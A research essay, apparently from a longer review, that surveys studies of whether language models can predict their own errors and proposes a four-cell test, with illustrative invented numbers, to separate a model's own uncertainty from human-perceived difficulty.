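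In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model predicts its own behavior better than another model can. They trained one model to predict features of its own answers, such as whether a number would be even or odd, or what the second character would be. They then trained a different model on the same facts about the first one. On new kinds of task, Llama 70B was 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's behavior, although GPT-4o was generally the stronger model.

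In another experiment, further training changed a model's behavior without teaching it anything about the change. The model's predictions of its own behavior shifted to match, which is hard to explain if it had only memorized facts about its old behavior. However, without special training the models did no better than always guessing the most common response, and even with it they failed on longer tasks such as writing a story.

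Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found that models had no noticeable advantage in predicting their own errors. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether each model would answer MMLU exam questions correctly. When shown only the question, Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. When also shown the answer, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the right answers.

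The forecasts made from the question alone are weaker evidence than they seem. Llama gets about 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting "right" would have been about as accurate as either forecaster. Comparing accuracy could easily hide a small amount of self-knowledge, so AUROC would be a better measure.

The two studies may not conflict, because they test different things. A model can predict the second character of its answer just by working out what it would output, but predicting whether the answer is correct also requires some information about the truth. A model that is wrong about a fact may be just as wrong when it checks its own answer, and a stronger model can be better at judging correctness. Llama could therefore predict better than Qwen that Llama would answer "Belmopan" and still be worse at detecting that "Belmopan" is wrong.

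A model that predicts itself better than it predicts another model may not be introspecting. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that the two models may differ in their training data or in what they learn easily, and either difference could explain the result.

### Learning from other models' mistakes

Xiao and colleagues argue that a record of past answers is more useful than self-knowledge. They trained one small model, Qwen3 8B, on the right and wrong answers of eight models. The trained model predicted each model's errors better than a version trained only on that model's record. The AUROC rose from 0.811 to 0.865 for Gemma 3 27B and from 0.857 to 0.890 for Llama 3.1 8B.

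At a selective risk of 5%, this predictor also allowed 30% more coverage than Llama 3 70B's own confidence did. A developer who only wants fewer errors may therefore do better with an outside predictor than with the model's own confidence.

The result is further evidence that a model could predict many of its own errors using only information about what is hard for models in general.

Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, found that models have some ability to predict which questions will be hard for them. The researchers gave models groups of four MMLU questions with their answers, and asked them to rank the questions by how hard each would be for them. Large models put about 70% of the pairs in the right order and small ones about 60%, compared with 50% by guessing. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones (68.3% and 68.7%).

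This result may not show even modest self-knowledge, because the researchers didn't ask a second model to rank the same questions. Their measure of difficulty also included the length of the model's answer. An algebra problem predictably needs a longer answer than a geography question, so some of the success probably came from the subject alone.

### Letting a teammate answer

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests models' self-knowledge through their behavior instead of asking them about themselves. In its Delegate Game, a model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate, and the goal is to maximize the team's correct answers. The model first sees how the teammate did on other questions. A model with self-knowledge should pass the teammate the questions it would get wrong and answer the rest.

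Ackerman compared each decision with the model's answer in an earlier test without a teammate. He also controlled for surface cues such as topic and question length. For GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, he controlled for human difficulty ratings too, which Kumaran and colleagues didn't do.

Many of the 17 models showed some sign of self-knowledge, and newer models generally showed more. But with the cues removed, the correlation between a model's earlier correctness and its decision to answer never exceeded 0.3. Here too, the decision correlated more strongly with the model's earlier uncertainty, measured by the spread of its probabilities over the answers, reaching almost 0.5 for the best model.

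Ackerman asked models what share of college-educated people would know each answer, and combined these estimates with the other cues. Together, these measures of visible difficulty often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own uncertainty did. Some cues misled models. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those questions.

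The models gained little from using their own uncertainty to decide when to delegate. Good delegation should make the team more accurate than either member alone, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved this, by 5.4 points on GPQA and 8.6 points on SimpleQA. A low delegation rate doesn't show that a model lacks useful signals of its uncertainty, because some models may have had those signals but been biased against delegating. OpenAI's models, in particular, nearly always answered too many questions themselves.

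In a second game, Ackerman told models that their earlier answer was wrong and asked for a different one, without showing them the earlier answer. To change it deliberately, a model has to know what it would have said. He compared the results with a neutral version in which the earlier answer had been "lost in transmission". Several models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but the best achieved only about half the possible improvement. GPT-4o did well in this game, which fits Binder and colleagues' finding that models can have some access to what they would say.

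The newest models in these games date from August 2025. If the trend has continued, current models may do better.

### A four-cell test

None of these experiments separates human difficulty, the model's own errors and its confidence on the same questions. To separate them, a test would need questions that differ in difficulty for people and the model. Each question then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is easy or hard for people and easy or hard for the model.

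Researchers could build the test as follows:

1. **Measure the model's errors.** Ask each question 20 times without allowing the model to abstain. Record its confidence as well as its answers. If it still refuses, ask again with multiple-choice options. Dropping those questions, as Ackerman did with refused short-answer questions, may remove the cases where the model is least sure.
2. **Measure human difficulty.** Give the same questions to at least 30 people and count their errors, using an answer key that doesn't depend on their votes. Ratings alone wouldn't be enough, since people can misjudge what others will find hard.
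3. **Balance the four cells.** Choose equal numbers of questions for each cell, including many more than usual on which people and the model disagree.
4. **Allow the model to abstain.** Ask the questions again in new conversations and compare how often it declines those in each cell.

The third step may require a large pool of questions. In the exam study, hardly any questions were easy for students and hard for most models. If only 1% of the pool is of this kind, finding 200 such questions means testing about 20,000.

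Searching a large pool also turns up questions that look hard only by chance. Suppose a question counts as hard if the model gets it wrong in at least 10 of 20 attempts. A question with a true error rate of 30% then has about a 5% chance of being counted as hard. Researchers should therefore test the model again on the selected questions and use only the new results to sort them.

Each source should also supply questions for all four cells. If all the questions that are easy for people and hard for the model were spelling puzzles, the model could do well by declining every spelling puzzle.

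### Two invented models

The next example uses 800 questions, with 200 in each cell. For simplicity, two models have the same error rates when they must answer. They get 5% of their easy questions wrong and 70% of their hard ones. Model A mostly follows its own uncertainty and model B mostly follows human difficulty:

| Questions | Errors when forced to answer | Model A abstains | Model B abstains |
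|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for people and the model | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Easy for people, hard for the model | 70% | 60% | 10% |
| Hard for people, easy for the model | 5% | 10% | 60% |
| Hard for people and the model | 70% | 65% | 65% |

Both models decline 280 questions, so their coverage is 65%. They also behave the same way when people and the model agree about difficulty. They differ in the middle two rows, where model A declines most of the questions it would get wrong and model B declines most of those it would get right.

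Model A's average abstention rate is 62.5% on questions that are hard for the model and 7.5% on those that are easy for it, a difference of 55 percentage points. The difference between questions that are hard and easy for humans is only 5 points. For model B, the difference is 5 points by model difficulty and 55 points by human difficulty.

If abstentions are random within each cell, model A gets about 24% of its answers wrong and model B about 36%. Declining questions at random would give an error rate of 37.5%, so model B's abstentions barely lower its error rate.

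An ordinary test could easily miss this. Suppose that of the 800 questions, 500 were easy for both people and the model, 200 were hard for both, 80 were hard only for people, and 20 were hard only for the model. With unchanged abstention rates in each cell, model A would have a selective risk of 13.1% and model B 14.6%. Most of the questions would come from cells where the models behave identically, so the test needs extra questions from the other two cells.

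Real results will probably fall between these patterns. With 200 questions per cell and abstention rates near 30%, a 10-point difference between two cells is a little over twice its standard error. A test of this size can detect a moderate effect, but smaller effects would need more questions.

### Ruling out surface cues

Model A's pattern shows that it doesn't simply follow human difficulty. It could still have learned which questions tend to be hard for language models, such as long sums or questions with many negatives. A regression can account for some of this:

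$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{abstain})=\beta_0+\beta_1 e+\beta_2 h+\beta_3 e'+\beta_4 s$$

Here *e* is the model's error rate on the question, *h* is the human error rate, *e*′ is a second model's error rate and *s* is surface cues such as length, topic and wording. The logit is the logarithm of the odds of abstaining. If β₁ is clearly above zero, the model abstains more on questions where its error rate is higher, after controlling for *h*, *e*′ and *s*.

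The second model helps because researchers can't list every surface cue. A hidden feature that makes a question hard for models in general should raise both models' error rates. The two models should have similar overall accuracy but make different mistakes. Otherwise, their error rates would be too closely related to separate.

A more direct check uses only questions on which the two models differ. Take 200 that only model A gets wrong and 200 that only another model, C, gets wrong. Suppose the results are:

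| Questions | Model A abstains | Model C abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Only A gets wrong | 45% | 15% |
| Only C gets wrong | 20% | 40% |

Models A and C each abstain more on their own errors than on the other's. A cue that both models use in the same way couldn't produce this pattern, because it would make both abstain more on the same set of questions.

This still wouldn't prove that the models assess their own uncertainty on each question. Model A might have learned in training that it is bad at chemistry, and model C that it is bad at history. Comparing questions within the same narrow topic would make that explanation less likely. The regression can also include the confidence recorded in the first step. If confidence explains most of the remaining link between errors and abstention, the model is probably using an estimate of its uncertainty on the particular question.

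When a model fails the test by abstaining on few of its errors, its confidence may not distinguish errors from correct answers, or its confidence may be useful but not used to decide when to abstain. Developers would need to improve the confidence signal in the first case and the decision rule in the second.

### Changing the price of a mistake

Researchers can then keep the questions the same and change the penalty for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0. A model that knew its chance of being right would make these choices:

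| Chance of being right | Wrong answer loses 1 point | Wrong answer loses 3 points | Wrong answer loses 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Answer | Abstain | Abstain |
| 80% | Answer | Answer | Abstain |
| 95% | Answer | Answer | Answer |

This part of the test needs questions with a range of error rates, because a model should always answer the ones it almost never gets wrong. The order in which the model starts declining questions matters more than the exact penalty at which it declines each one. GPT-4o abstained too early in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, but a model can be too cautious and still decline the questions it is least certain about first.

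Human difficulty should not affect the order in which a model stops answering questions as the penalty for wrong answers rises. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on each of two questions, one that most people miss and one that most people get right. It should stop answering both at the same penalty. If it consistently stops answering the question that most people miss at a lower penalty, human difficulty is influencing its decisions. If it declines more questions of every kind as the penalty rises, it has only become less likely to answer overall.

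Researchers who can change a model's internal activity could also test this by steering. They could find a direction for confidence using answers the model gives when it isn't allowed to abstain, then compare the effect of steering along it with that of random directions of the same size. If abstentions follow the model's own uncertainty, a small increase in confidence should make the model answer questions that were just below its confidence threshold but still decline those on which it was least confident.
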